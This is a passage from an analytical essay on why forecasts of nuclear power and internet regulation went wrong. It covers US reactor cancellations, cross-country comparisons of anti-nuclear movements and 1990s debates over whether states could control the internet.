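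Opponents also proposed ballot measures. In June 1976 Californians voted two to one against a measure that would have tightly restricted nuclear power, and that November voters in six other states rejected similar proposals. A forecaster who took these votes as a sign that the public supported the industry would have missed the milder laws that California's legislature had passed shortly before the June vote. Those laws barred new reactor sites until the federal government solved the problem of nuclear waste, and the Energy Information Administration links them to the cancellation of four reactors. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the ban on new plants.

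On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread their instruments, and part of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, but federal regulators reacted quickly and issued no operating licences for ten months. By McPeak's count, 22% of the country's nuclear capacity was shut for safety checks that spring, though a third of that capacity had closed before the accident over a separate problem. New rules then kept many existing plants offline for long periods. According to Gielecki and Hewlett, American reactors were offline more than 30% of the time in every year from 1979 to 1989.

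The accident also gave local governments a way to block new plants. Regulators now required an approved evacuation plan before a plant could open, and such a plan was hard to write without local authorities. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island in New York, decided that the area around the Shoreham plant could not be evacuated safely and refused to help plan for it. Shoreham cost more than $5 billion and never sold electricity commercially. In 1989 Sacramento voters chose to close an operating reactor, Rancho Seco, partly because it broke down so often.

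### Reactors that nobody ordered

Courts, states and the public reacted strongly to nuclear power, and forecasters had made little or no allowance for this. That does not establish that the reaction caused the shortfall in capacity, but the number of reactors ordered gives a first estimate of its effect. American utilities ordered 251 reactors, totaling 246 gigawatts. If they had finished every reactor and kept it running, the country would have had 246 gigawatts in 2000, 30% of the AEC's low forecast. Actual capacity fell 727 gigawatts short of that forecast, and about 580 gigawatts of the shortfall, or 80%, was capacity that no utility ever ordered.

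Fear of lawsuits and delays may have discouraged some of those orders, but the timing suggests that slower growth in demand was the main reason. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974 and only four in 1975. In October 1973 Arab oil producers had begun an embargo that raised fuel prices and helped push the economy into recession. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of Congress, examined the effect on utilities in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of its 1984 report on nuclear power. Electricity use grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 but by only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. Demand doubles in about ten years at the first rate and in 27 years at the second. Most utilities had forecast demand by extending the old trend, without allowing for prices or economic growth.

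A contributor to the bulletin of the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, extended the trends of the boom years and found that American electricity demand would at least triple in two decades, with nuclear plants supplying about half, but warned readers to examine the assumptions first. Tripling every two decades would have meant 4.7-fold growth between 1972 and 2000, but demand only slightly more than doubled. If the AEC's low forecast is scaled down in proportion, 825 gigawatts becomes about 380. By this rough calculation, slower demand would account for some 60% of the shortfall, without counting any effect of lawsuits. The AEC may have assumed somewhat slower growth than this, which would make the share smaller.

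The shortfall in reactors did not leave the country short of power. Utilities increased their total capacity by almost half between 1973 and 1982. Their reserve margin, the spare capacity above the year's peak demand, rose from about 21% to about 33%.

### When utilities cancelled, and why

By the end of 1982 utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, or 45% of the capacity they had ordered. Studies of how fast new energy technologies can spread now use that figure as a standard failure rate. In *Beyond Aggregate Failure Rates*, Aksoy, Böse and colleagues object that a single percentage leaves out when the cancellations came, the utilities' reasons and the state of the economy. They propose to study the cancellations reactor by reactor. The Energy Information Administration's yearly counts support their objection.

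| Years | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled | Gigawatts cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1974 | 107 | 14 | 13 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 38 | 41 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 | 55 |

Fifty-two of the 100 cancellations and the last reactor order came before 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. No reactor that a utility ordered after 1973 was ever finished. Davis concludes that the building boom ended in 1974, and the AEC's last annual report on the industry supports this. By September of that year utilities had postponed 70 reactors and cancelled nine, which the AEC blamed on falling demand and difficulty raising money. The delays after the Calvert Cliffs ruling had cleared by then and the AEC was approving construction permits in 19 months, so licensing was not the obstacle.

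The accident may still have mattered a great deal to the remaining plants. Before 1980, utilities cancelled only reactors they had not started building. From 1980 to 1982, they abandoned 18 that were already under construction, some after spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

The Energy Information Administration's contractor took the reasons for each cancellation from state commission rulings or asked the utility. Lower forecasts of demand contributed to 52 of the 100 cancellations, lack of money to 44, changing regulation to 38 and the loss of nuclear power's cost advantage to 18. State authorities refused permission for six reactors. Most cancellations had more than one reason, and no utility gave changing federal regulation as its only reason. Official decisions directly blocked about a dozen reactors, counting the six state refusals, three reactors whose sites federal regulators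 rejected and four that California's law stopped.

Utilities had an interest in these answers. A state commission would let them charge customers for an abandoned plant only if they had spent the money prudently, so they had good reason to blame events outside their control, such as a recession or a regulator's decisions, rather than their own errors of judgement.

*Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, covered power stations of all kinds. Its list of causes also began with demand, followed by finance, a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system, and doubts about nuclear power.

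### The case against the regulators

Slower demand explains why utilities built fewer power stations, but not why they stopped choosing nuclear ones. The move away from nuclear power is the best evidence for those who blame regulation. In the eleven years when utilities cancelled 100 reactors, they cancelled only 39 units that burned coal, oil or gas. For 1988 to 1991 they were still planning 43 gigawatts of coal plants but only 11 of nuclear, and the OTA expected them to cancel much of the nuclear capacity.

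The OTA traced the preference for coal mainly to cost. Allowing for inflation, reactors that utilities expected to complete in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those completed in 1971. Coal plants, which faced new pollution rules of their own, cost about three times as much. A coal plant also took 40 to 50% less time to build.

The main dispute is over how much of the increase in nuclear costs came from regulation. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, finds that costs fell with experience until the late 1960s and 1970s, when the trend reversed, and treats the reversal as a disruption that deprived the world of large benefits. But the early decline is weaker evidence of learning than it appears, because the first fixed-price plants sold for less than they cost to build. The reversal also began before most of the new rules. Reactors ordered in 1965 cost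 about twice what their buyers had expected, and those ordered in 1968 about three times. Regulation in the 1970s added to those costs, but builders had also scaled up quickly from small reactors and assumed that costs would fall as they learned. Forecasts of construction time were too low as well. In 1974 the AEC expected 60 months, but plants completed between 1971 and 1978 took 78 on average.

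*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) reviews the research and gives weight to both regulation and management as explanations. It links the industry's poor labour productivity to design changes that regulators ordered during construction. It also cites Eash-Gates and colleagues, who found in 2020 that productivity at American nuclear sites had declined continuously since the 1970s, in recent projects as well as old ones. They found that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, caused more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. Both bad management and regulation can raise indirect costs, the latter because someone has to document and inspect every change.

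Interest makes it impossible to separate the two explanations completely. The table shows how much interest adds to the cost of a plant that takes $1 billion to build, assuming the utility spends the money evenly and interest builds up until the plant opens.

| Interest rate | Six years to build | Twelve years to build |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $170 million | $370 million |
| 12% | $460 million | $1,240 million |

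Slower construction alone adds $200 million, and higher interest alone adds about $300 million. Together they add $1,070 million, so more than half of the increase occurs only because both happened at once. American utilities were in roughly this position. The average return on newly issued A-rated utility bonds rose from 4.7% in 1965 to 13.4% in 1980. Regulators caused part of the delay, but some utilities also deliberately slowed construction because they were short of cash or no longer needed the power soon.

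The shortage of money was partly institutional too. Inflation raised utilities' costs, and state commissions, under pressure from consumer groups, were slow to let them raise prices. By 1981 the average utility's shares sold for 70% of the book value of its assets, so issuing new shares to pay for a reactor hurt existing shareholders. The Energy Information Administration points out that a commission that wanted a plant could always have made it affordable by approving higher prices. The public's reaction to electricity bills did the most harm to the plants that cost the most to build.

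The OTA concluded in 1984 that nuclear power had become "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider", and judged that the reactor cancellations had been sensible given the uncertainty about demand and cost. Five years later, GAO reported that utilities were still not ordering reactors, because of higher costs and strong public opposition.

Soon after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, GAO estimated what would happen if regulators issued no more construction permits and utilities finished every plant that already had one. It projected that capacity would peak at 152 gigawatts and stay there into the early 1990s, compared with 340 gigawatts by 2000 if the accident had no effect. Regulators never stopped issuing permits altogether, but utilities placed no new orders and abandoned dozens of reactors they had already ordered. Capacity in the early 1990s was about 100 gigawatts.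 GAO's forecast was about 50 percent too high, even though it assumed a harsher official reaction than the one that followed, because it also assumed that utilities would want to finish the plants they had started.

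## Nuclear power outside the United States

In the 1970s, Western European governments planned to build much the same reactors as American utilities, felt the same oil shock and met similar protests. But France completed every reactor its state utility ordered, while West Germany issued no construction licences for five years. Because the technology barely varied, comparing these countries helps separate the effect of institutions from those of engineering and demand, which is hard to do with the American record alone.

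### Open and closed, strong and weak

The best-known comparison of anti-nuclear movements is the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), which covers France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The four movements drew on similar kinds of people and faced similar alliances of officials and industry, but they behaved differently and had different effects. Kitschelt attributed these differences to each country's "political opportunity structure", the features of a political system that help or hinder outsiders and change too slowly for protesters to alter during a campaign.

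Kitschelt classified each state by how open and how strong it was. A state is *open* if outside groups can easily bring demands to it, for example through several competing parties, a legislature independent of the government, or regular contact between ministries and interest groups. It is *strong* if it can carry out the policies it adopts, which is easier with a centralised administration, control over the firms involved and courts that seldom interfere.

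A state's openness should determine the form of protest. Opponents would lobby, petition, sue and campaign in referendums in open states, and march and occupy building sites in closed ones. The effect of the protest should depend on the state's strength. A strong state could change course deliberately or push its programme through, whereas a weak one would be unable to finish the programme or replace it. The table lists these classes beside two measures of what happened. The delays are Kitschelt's averages for plants due between 1976 and 1980. The last column comes from *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb's study of 18 countries up to the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

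| Country | Openness | Strength | Delay by the early 1980s | Delay by 1984 | Planned reactors not built or closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | 17 months | 26 months | 8% |
| France | Closed | Strong | 16 months | 16 months | 0% |
| United States | Open | Weak | 74 months | 86 months | 40% |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | 42 months | 56 months | 34% |

The two strong states had much shorter delays and finished nearly all their reactors. Demand slowed in all four countries, so it cannot explain the whole gap. But Kolb's percentages overstate the effect of protest, since they include reactors that utilities dropped because they no longer needed the power, as many American utilities did.

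The predictions about the form of protest have fared worse. Hilson argues in *Critiquing Kitschelt* that Kitschelt's framework fails because he was wrong about how often French opponents went to court. Kolb's account supports Hilson on the number of lawsuits. French groups sued over more than 14 planned plants between 1975 and 1981, and they filed about as many cases per reactor as German groups did. They lost because France had no nuclear energy statute, only regulations and decrees, so judges could examine little besides procedure. Rucht (1990), in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, also found the framework too simple to explain the variety of groups and tactics in the United States, France and West Germany.

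Kriesi points out in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements* that the same institutions make a state both open and weak. Federalism and strong courts give opponents more places to intervene and make decisions harder to impose. By this reasoning West Germany was fairly open, and Kriesi attributes the bitterness of its conflicts to the authorities' long habit of treating challengers as enemies. German protesters could often block a project but had little hope of getting a new policy adopted. The distinction between blocking projects and winning new policies fits nuclear power well, since its opponents mostly wanted to stop something.

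In Kolb's larger sample, the result depends heavily on which countries are included. Kolb rated each state's openness and correlated it with the share of the nuclear programme that failed. Across all 18 countries the correlation was only 0.11. It rose to 0.51 after Kolb removed Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had no nuclear plants when their movements began. Governments there had spent little and could back out cheaply, so opponents did not need many ways to obstruct them. Disagreement among political leaders correlated more strongly with failure, at about 0.6 in both samples. However, Kolb rated that disagreement from histories written after the outcome was known, and a forecaster in 1973 would have found it much harder to judge.

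Austria's government wrongly forecast how its own public would react to nuclear power. In 1978 the ruling Social Democrats called a referendum on a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, expecting to win. Voters rejected the reactor by 50.5% to 49.5%, and it never produced electricity. Austria had few other veto points (places where one body can block or delay a project), and the government created this one by calling the vote.

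### France

In March 1974, five months after the oil embargo began, French Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a rapid expansion of nuclear power without a vote in parliament. The state-owned Électricité de France (EDF), the only large utility, ordered reactors in long series of nearly identical designs. Opponents had been organising since 1971, earlier than in West Germany. In July 1977 between 40,000 and 60,000 people marched on the site of an experimental reactor at Creys-Malville. Police fought with some of them, and a grenade killed one protester. According to Kolb, the movement never fully recovered and the government did not change its policy.

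French planners' errors about demand were as large as the American ones. PEON, an official advisory commission, assumed that electricity use would double about every ten years. The report *Nuclear Power: the great illusion*, by French critics of the programme, compares the commission's forecasts with actual consumption. In 1973 the commission forecast consumption of 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, but the actual figure was about 430. In 1979, when the slowdown was already visible, it still forecast 530 to 700 for 2000.

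American utilities responded to the same forecasting mistake by cancelling reactors, 138 by the French critics' count, but EDF did not cancel any orders. François Mitterrand's new government did drop a planned plant at Plogoff in Brittany in 1981, after years of local resistance. EDF dealt with its surplus by promoting electric heating and exporting power. France's institutions allowed the state to build the reactors even though the forecast behind them had failed, but they did not make its forecasts any better.

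Even in France, where the state met very little effective resistance, nuclear capacity fell far short of planners' later projections. The last PEON reports projected 158 gigawatts by 2000, but France had about 63. About 40 of the missing gigawatts were to come from "fast breeder" reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. France built only one at full commercial scale, at Creys-Malville, and closed it in 1998 after the Green Party joined the government.

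### West Germany

West Germany's 1974 energy programme called for at least 45 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1985, but only about 16 were running that year. Unlike France, West Germany had state governments with real power, independent administrative courts and parties that could disagree about energy.

The conflict began with local grievances. At Wyhl, in the south-west, winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers would change the climate of their vineyards. A few hundred people occupied the site in early 1975. Police removed them, but several thousand people then reoccupied it. In March a court in Freiburg withdrew the order that had let construction start while lawsuits were pending, because it doubted that a delay would cause a power shortage. The occupation lasted most of the year, and the reactor was never built.

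In late 1976 the West German authorities announced a permit for a plant at Brokdorf, near Hamburg, only after the builder had moved in equipment overnight under police guard. Two weeks later thousands of protesters fought the police there. The dispute split both governing parties, the Social Democrats and the Liberals. Parliament had recently amended the law to require every precaution that science and technology allowed, so judges had to decide technical questions. In 1977 courts suspended construction at four sites. The judges in the Brokdorf case asked how they could identify the public interest when politicians disagreed about it.

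The government then made new licences depend on a workable plan for nuclear waste, and officials issued none between July 1977 and July 1982. Builders eventually completed most of the plants they had already started, including Brokdorf. The courts mainly caused delays and permanently closed only one plant, at Mülheim-Kärlich. Kolb cites an estimate from the industry's own magazine that a kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs and would have cost 6.1 without court orders and changes in safety rules. The industry had reason to blame its opponents, so the difference is probably an upper limit on the added cost.

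Uekoetter (2012), in *Fukushima and the Lessons of History*, writes that West German utilities realised in the 1980s that they had planned more reactors than the country needed. In his account, the protesters saved them a great deal of money. A forecaster who underestimated resistance and overestimated demand would have predicted too many reactors for both reasons, and the shortfall alone doesn't show how much each error contributed.

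In 2000 a German government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to limit each reactor's lifetime output, which would have closed the last one in about 2022. Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years in autumn 2010. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within days Merkel suspended the extension for three months, and the states closed the oldest reactors. On 30 June parliament voted to close the rest by 2022, with 513 of the 600 votes cast in favour.

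A forecast based on German law as it stood in December 2010 would have had the country's reactors running well into the 2030s, while one based on the law of 2000 would have been nearly right about when they closed. Uekoetter describes Fukushima as accelerating the end of an industry that had been in decline for over three decades and had begun no new project since 1982. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months later than planned because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They were the only three whose construction began after the licensing freeze of 1977 to 1982.

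### Sweden's long phase-out

Swedes voted on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident. All three options on the ballot led to an eventual phase-out. Two of them, which together won 58% of the vote, allowed the country to finish and use 12 reactors, six of which were not yet running. The third, closure within ten years, won 39%. Parliament then set 2010 as the deadline for the phase-out.

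Sweden finished all 12 reactors, and ten were still running in 2010. Parliament had decided in 1988, after Chernobyl, to close two reactors in the mid-1990s, but it dropped that plan in 1991. The government closed the two reactors at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, in 1999 and 2005. In June 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to let utilities replace old reactors with new ones. Four more closed between 2015 and 2020, mainly because low electricity prices and a tax on reactors had made them unprofitable.

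Sweden's parliament changed its electricity target in 2023 from fully renewable to fully "fossil-free", which allows nuclear power, and then removed the limits on the number and location of reactors. The government now wants new capacity equal to ten large reactors by 2045, but no construction had begun by the end of 2025.

Anyone who took Sweden's 1980 decision to phase out nuclear power literally would have overestimated how strongly the country would react against the technology. The parties had agreed on a closing date thirty years away, which settled the immediate dispute but did not bind the politicians who would be in office by then. Kitschelt's distinction between strong and weak states does little to explain this, because it concerns whether a state can carry out a policy, not how long the policy will last.

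### One accident, many reactions

Fukushima pushed nuclear power up the political agenda, but countries reacted very differently. In June 2011 about 94% of Italian voters rejected a return to nuclear power, which Italy had given up after Chernobyl. Switzerland decided to build no more reactors. China suspended approvals for new plants and resumed them the following year. France kept its reactors, though in 2015 its parliament set a target of reducing nuclear power from about three quarters of the country's electricity to half by 2025. Parliament postponed the target in 2019 and abolished it in 2023.

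Japan reacted most strongly. By Kolb's measure, Japanese opponents had prevented no part of the nuclear programme before 1986. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, all the country's reactors gradually shut down, and a new regulator required costly changes before any could restart. Utilities also customarily seek the agreement of the local mayor and governor before a restart. The first reactors restarted in 2015, and the IAEA still classes 23 reactors, most of them Japanese, as suspended.

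The IAEA changed its forecasts little after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In 2010 its low estimate of world nuclear capacity in 2030 was 546 gigawatts, and in 2011 it cut this by 8%, to 501. Operating capacity was 377 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, expects reactors now under construction to add 54 by 2030 (*World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026*, 2026). Even the reduced estimate therefore looks too high.

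### The global forecasts

In 1976 the IAEA predicted about 2,500 gigawatts worldwide by 2000, roughly seven times the actual figure. But forecasts for individual countries erred in both directions. Kolb compared forecasts published in 1974 and 1982 with countries' actual capacity in 1988 and 1990. A positive figure means the country built more than forecast.

| Country | 1974 forecast for 1988 | 1982 forecast for 1990 |
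|---|---|---|
| Belgium | +324% | +4% |
| France | +150% | +1% |
| Sweden | +32% | +9% |
| West Germany | 0% | −9% |
| Japan | +89% | −31% |
| Spain | 0% | −43% |
| United States | −57% | −13% |
| Italy | −100% | −100% |

The 1974 forecasts for France and Belgium were too low because they did not account for the programmes that governments launched to promote nuclear power after the oil shock. The 1982 forecasts were mostly better, partly because many of the reactors were already under construction and the forecasters knew about the protests. Two of the largest remaining errors came from political decisions. Spain's Socialists won the election of October 1982, stopped work on five plants and declared a moratorium, and Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987. Japan also fell short of its forecast, but without a comparable political cause.

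Longer projections came increasingly from computer models. In 1981 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, published a study of world energy up to 2030. In both of its main scenarios, nuclear power supplied about 23% of the world's primary energy in 2030, more than half of it from breeder reactors. Nuclear power supplies about 4.5% today. In 1984 Bill Keepin and Brian Wynne, who had worked at the institute, showed that small changes in the assumed costs could overturn the results, which largely reproduced the modellers' assumptions.

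Lo Piano, Lőrincz and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking the modeling process for energy policy making*, returned to this model four decades later. They argue that it gave some policies too much certainty and so closed off alternatives too early. Their remedies include "sensitivity auditing", which examines a model's assumptions as well as its numbers. Lo Piano told SciTechDaily that it was worrying when decisions relied on a few models whose limits nobody questioned.

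*The "Nuclear Energy Paradox"* (Böse, Wimmers and colleagues, 2026) collects long-term projections from the IAEA and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mainly rich countries on energy. It also covers models used in climate research, including MESSAGE, a descendant of the IIASA work. Böse and colleagues found that projections of strong growth had recurred since the 1970s and repeatedly diverged from what happened. Such projections often assume large cost reductions. Böse and colleagues call the visions behind these assumptions "nuclear imaginaries" and note that these visions can stay hypothetical for decades.

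Their explanation concerns technology and cost more than politics, but the two are linked. Models of this kind calculate the cheapest mix of plants that meets demand, so public opposition appears only if the modeller adds it as an extra cost or a limit on construction. *Energy and Climate Scenarios Paradoxically Assume Considerable Nuclear Energy Growth* (von Hirschhausen, Steigerwald and colleagues, 2023) reports that average nuclear output doubles by 2050 and quadruples by 2100 in the scenarios used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Many of those scenarios are not forecasts, because the modellers start from a climate target and work out how to reach it. A shortfall in nuclear capacity doesn't refute such a scenario, though it casts doubt on whether the path was ever feasible.

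Forecasters adjusted to the long stagnation, some of them too much. World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power* notes that in 2000 the IEA forecast 323 gigawatts for 2020, 22% below the actual figure. The association's own forecast was within 1%, but the actual figure it used included Japanese reactors that had been idle since the Fukushima accident.

Between 2020 and 2026, the IAEA raised its low estimate of nuclear capacity in 2050 by 77%, from 363 to 641 gigawatts, and its high estimate from 715 to 1,045, while the world's actual capacity hardly changed. The agency was responding to new policies, much as the American forecasters of 1972 had responded to new reactor orders. Policies are weaker evidence than orders because no buyer has yet committed any money.

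### Reversals and consent in the 2020s

Governments have become more favourable to nuclear power. South Korea abandoned its phase-out in 2022, and the World Bank ended its ban on financing nuclear power in 2025. The same year, the Swiss government proposed lifting the ban on new plants that voters had approved in 2017. At the United Nations climate conference in Dubai in 2023, a group of countries pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, and 38 countries now support the goal.

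Existing laws and procedures have also hindered these reversals. Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025, but two reactors still closed that autumn under the old timetable. Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025 and held a referendum on restarting it in August. About three quarters of those who voted were in favour, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

The more cautious of the IEA's two main scenarios counts only policies already in force and projects 728 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2050. The other adds policies that governments have proposed and projects 784. Neither assumes that governments will meet their aspirational targets. Both assume that today's support will last for 25 years, though Germany's 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes lasted only a few months and Sweden's phase-out date was overturned before it arrived. According to the World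 Nuclear Association's *Nuclear capacity or generation in energy scenarios*, the IEA recognises that government policy affects nuclear construction more than it affects other sources of electricity.

The industry's own 2026 outlook is higher, at 1,457 gigawatts in 2050 if governments meet all their targets. No project has yet been identified for 559 of those gigawatts, so nobody knows which communities would have to accept the plants. Another 230 would come from reactors between 60 and 80 years old, an age that no power reactor has yet reached. The association rates countries on their policies, institutions and projects, including whether a plant has a site, licences and environmental approvals, but none of its listed indicators measures public opinion or local opposition. Public confidence is the last of its twelve recommendations to governments.

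Tripling nuclear capacity would require construction starts to rise to about six times their current rate by the mid-2030s. Builders started eleven reactors in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia. Courts and voters in those two countries seldom stop a national programme, though protests can halt individual projects. In 2016, demonstrations led officials in the Chinese city of Lianyungang to suspend plans for a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant. Tripling capacity also depends on France, India, the United States and dozens of smaller states, where courts and voters can stop a programme.

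## The internet and the power of states

Nuclear forecasters seldom wrote down what they expected governments to do, so one has to infer it from their growth figures. In the 1990s, several people writing about the internet openly predicted that governments would try to control the network and fail.

The internet grew out of a network that the US Defense Department paid American universities to build from the late 1960s. In 1995 the government handed over the main long-distance lines to commercial companies, and the public began to go online in large numbers. Politicians reacted quickly, and on 8 February 1996 President Bill Clinton signed a telecommunications law that included the Communications Decency Act. Anyone who knowingly put "indecent" material online where people under 18 could see it risked two years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

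### A network without borders

John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the rock band the Grateful Dead, had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. Within a day of the signing, Barlow (1996), in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty where people meet online. He accused seven countries, including China, Germany, France and the United States, of putting up "guard posts" at the frontiers of cyberspace. He predicted that the posts might work briefly but would fail once digital media covered the world. The declaration is a manifesto, and Barlow admitted to "characteristic grandiosity", but his claim about guard posts is a testable forecast.

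Barlow argued that police cannot coerce people online because people have no bodies there. He also argued that governments cannot treat ideas as property because anyone can copy and distribute information endlessly at no cost.

Johnson and Post (1996) made the case in more detail in *Law And Borders*, a *Stanford Law Review* article. They argued that officials could not tell what was crossing their borders, because a message travels as fast and as cheaply to another continent as to the next street, and an internet address does not reliably reveal where a machine is. The volume was also too great to inspect. If officials installed filters, a determined user could make a connection appear to come from another country. If they claimed authority over every website their citizens could read, every other government could claim the same, and each website would then have to obey all the world's laws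 at once. Johnson and Post concluded that governments should treat cyberspace as a separate place and defer to the rules its users made, much as they let churches and clubs govern themselves.

Johnson and Post also limited their forecast, writing that efforts to control information at the border would probably be futile "at least in countries that hope to participate in global commerce". A government could forbid all access and lose the trade, or try to impose its law on the whole network, but they thought neither option would be attractive.

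Clinton, whose signature had provoked Barlow, later made a similar forecast about China. In March 2000 he was urging Congress to give China permanent normal trading status. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, Clinton (2000) said that China's internet addresses had grown from 2 million to 9 million in a year and would pass 20 million in 2000. He wished the Chinese government good luck with its crackdown, which he compared to nailing Jell-O to a wall. He said that trade did not guarantee political reform, but that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". Clinton was right about the growth, since China's official count reached 22.5 million users that December.

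### Cables, companies and staff

*Against Cyberanarchy* (Goldsmith, 1998), by the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, criticized the reasoning on the grounds that information can appear in a country only through hardware and software located there. Suppose a bookseller in Seattle sends a digital copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* to a reader in Singapore, and Singapore bans the book. If the bookseller has no office or property in Singapore, the government can do little to the firm, but it can punish the reader and order local internet providers to filter the bookseller's site.

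Goldsmith accepted that some people would get around such rules. Criminals crack safes and fifteen-year-olds get into bars with false identity cards, yet safes and age limits still work well enough to be worth having. He argued that a government needs only to make forbidden material harder or more expensive to obtain. He used the same reasoning to answer the worry that website owners would have to obey every country's laws at once. A government can seldom enforce its law against a website owner with no presence or assets in its territory, so most people who put something online need not worry about foreign laws such as Singapore's.

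Barlow could have seen evidence for this view before he wrote. In December 1995 Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an American online service with staff and servers in Germany, over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not block the groups for German customers alone, so it blocked them for all its customers. The case showed that officials in Bavaria could change what Americans read by threatening a local office, though those who doubted that states could regulate the network often cited it as an example of one country's law spilling over into others.

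Goldsmith and the law professor Tim Wu expanded the argument into a book, *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), which told how governments had repeatedly reasserted their power after the 1990s. According to *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, Gannon's review of the book, one of their arguments is that governments can regulate the businesses between publishers and readers, such as telephone companies, internet providers and card companies, without regulating the publishers or readers themselves. They illustrate it with Sealand, an old platform in the North Sea where a company offered to host websites beyond any state's reach. The company still needed other firms to carry its data and process its customers' payments, and all of those firms were in some country's territory.

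Gannon also describes a dispute over the directory that matches website names to machines. Jon Postel, an engineer who had long run it, disliked American plans for it in the late 1990s and persuaded most of the network's administrators to copy it from his own server. He backed down after White House officials threatened legal action.

Movius (2007) criticized Goldsmith and Wu's book for using Barlow as a straw man in what had been a more careful debate, and for paying too little attention to people who evade controls. Post had already replied to the original article in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"* (Post, 2002), arguing that scale made the difference because the internet had turned once-rare conflicts between national laws into an everyday matter. He was largely right. Such conflicts have multiplied, but they have mostly left websites with too many regulators rather than too few.

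### What people expected in the early 1990s

A collection at Elon University in North Carolina helps show whether Barlow's view was typical. In 2003 a professor, Janna Anderson, and 65 undergraduates gathered predictions about the internet made between 1990 and 1995. The collection now holds more than 4,200 predictions by about 1,000 people. The search began with a list of 200 well-known internet figures, so insiders are probably over-represented. The university acknowledges that Bill Gates is also slightly over-represented, because he wrote a whole book of predictions. The compilers did not mark the predictions right or wrong, since in 2003 it was too early to judge most of them.

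Forecasters' views of how the internet would affect state power depended on which power they had in mind. Elon University's *The Story Behind the 2004 Survey Questions* reports that predictions about surveillance leaned towards more tracking by governments and businesses, while predictions about copying leaned towards the view that nobody could stop it. Kevin Kelly, the editor of *Wired* magazine, wrote in 1994 that copyright law as people knew it would be dead in 50 years. Stewart Brand, another internet pioneer, suggested in 1995 that encrypted payments might leave governments with little to tax except possessions.

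People disagreed most about censorship. Elon University's record includes a 1995 statement that the internet was impossible to regulate effectively, and one from that December in which Senator Patrick Leahy said the country would never accept government censorship of computer communications. Seven weeks later the Senate passed the indecency law with only five votes against, one of them Leahy's. A businessman whom *The New York Times* quoted the same month feared that the government would succeed in setting moral standards online, which it had not done for print. In another Elon University entry, the writer expected control to come more from commercial pressure than from censors.

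The most accurate short-range forecast was an Associated Press story of 31 December 1995, which *Ah, the future* (Jim, 1996) copied to a mailing list of encryption enthusiasts. The story predicted that cyberspace would be regulated "kicking and screaming" in the coming year, that court battles over free speech would begin, and that the uncertainty would last several years. Clinton signed the indecency law 39 days after the story, and the American Civil Liberties Union sued the same day.

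### How later experts did

Elon University and the Pew Research Center went on to survey experts every few years. In the first survey, in 2004, the Pew Internet Project found that 59% of respondents expected governments and businesses to watch people more as computers spread into everyday objects. The experts volunteered to take part, so the percentages describe only those who answered.

Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020), in *Predicting the Internet*, looked back at eight forecasts for 2020 that experts had considered between 2005 and 2011. They gave no numerical scores. They set each forecast beside later developments and interviewed some of the people who had made the predictions. Two of the eight concerned institutions:

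| Survey | Forecast for 2020 | Experts who agreed | What the 2020 review found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | The internet makes governments, businesses and other institutions much more efficient and responsive | 72% | Mixed public views, and slow change |
| 2011 | Technology firms protect their users from government interference | 51% | Firms both cooperate with governments and resist them |

Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher who had answered the earlier survey, told Vogels and colleagues that he was surprised by how slowly organisations had changed. Stowe Boyd, who had been sceptical about the firms in 2011, described the internet of 2020 as a patchwork of national networks and said that in many of them companies openly helped repressive governments watch their citizens. The earlier survey gave no useful forecast because the experts had split almost evenly on whether the firms would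 protect people.

A later Pew Research Center survey, *Net Threats* (2014), asked experts whether the free flow of information online would be significantly worse by 2025. International Business Times' *Experts Fear Governments, Commercial Interests Will Hamper The Internet* reports that 35% said yes and 65% said no, though some of those who said no called their answer more a hope than a belief. The pessimists expected governments to block, filter and divide the network to keep political control. Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries on internet freedom, recorded a global decline every year from 2014 to 2025, so by that measure the pessimists were right.

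### American courts and the liability shield

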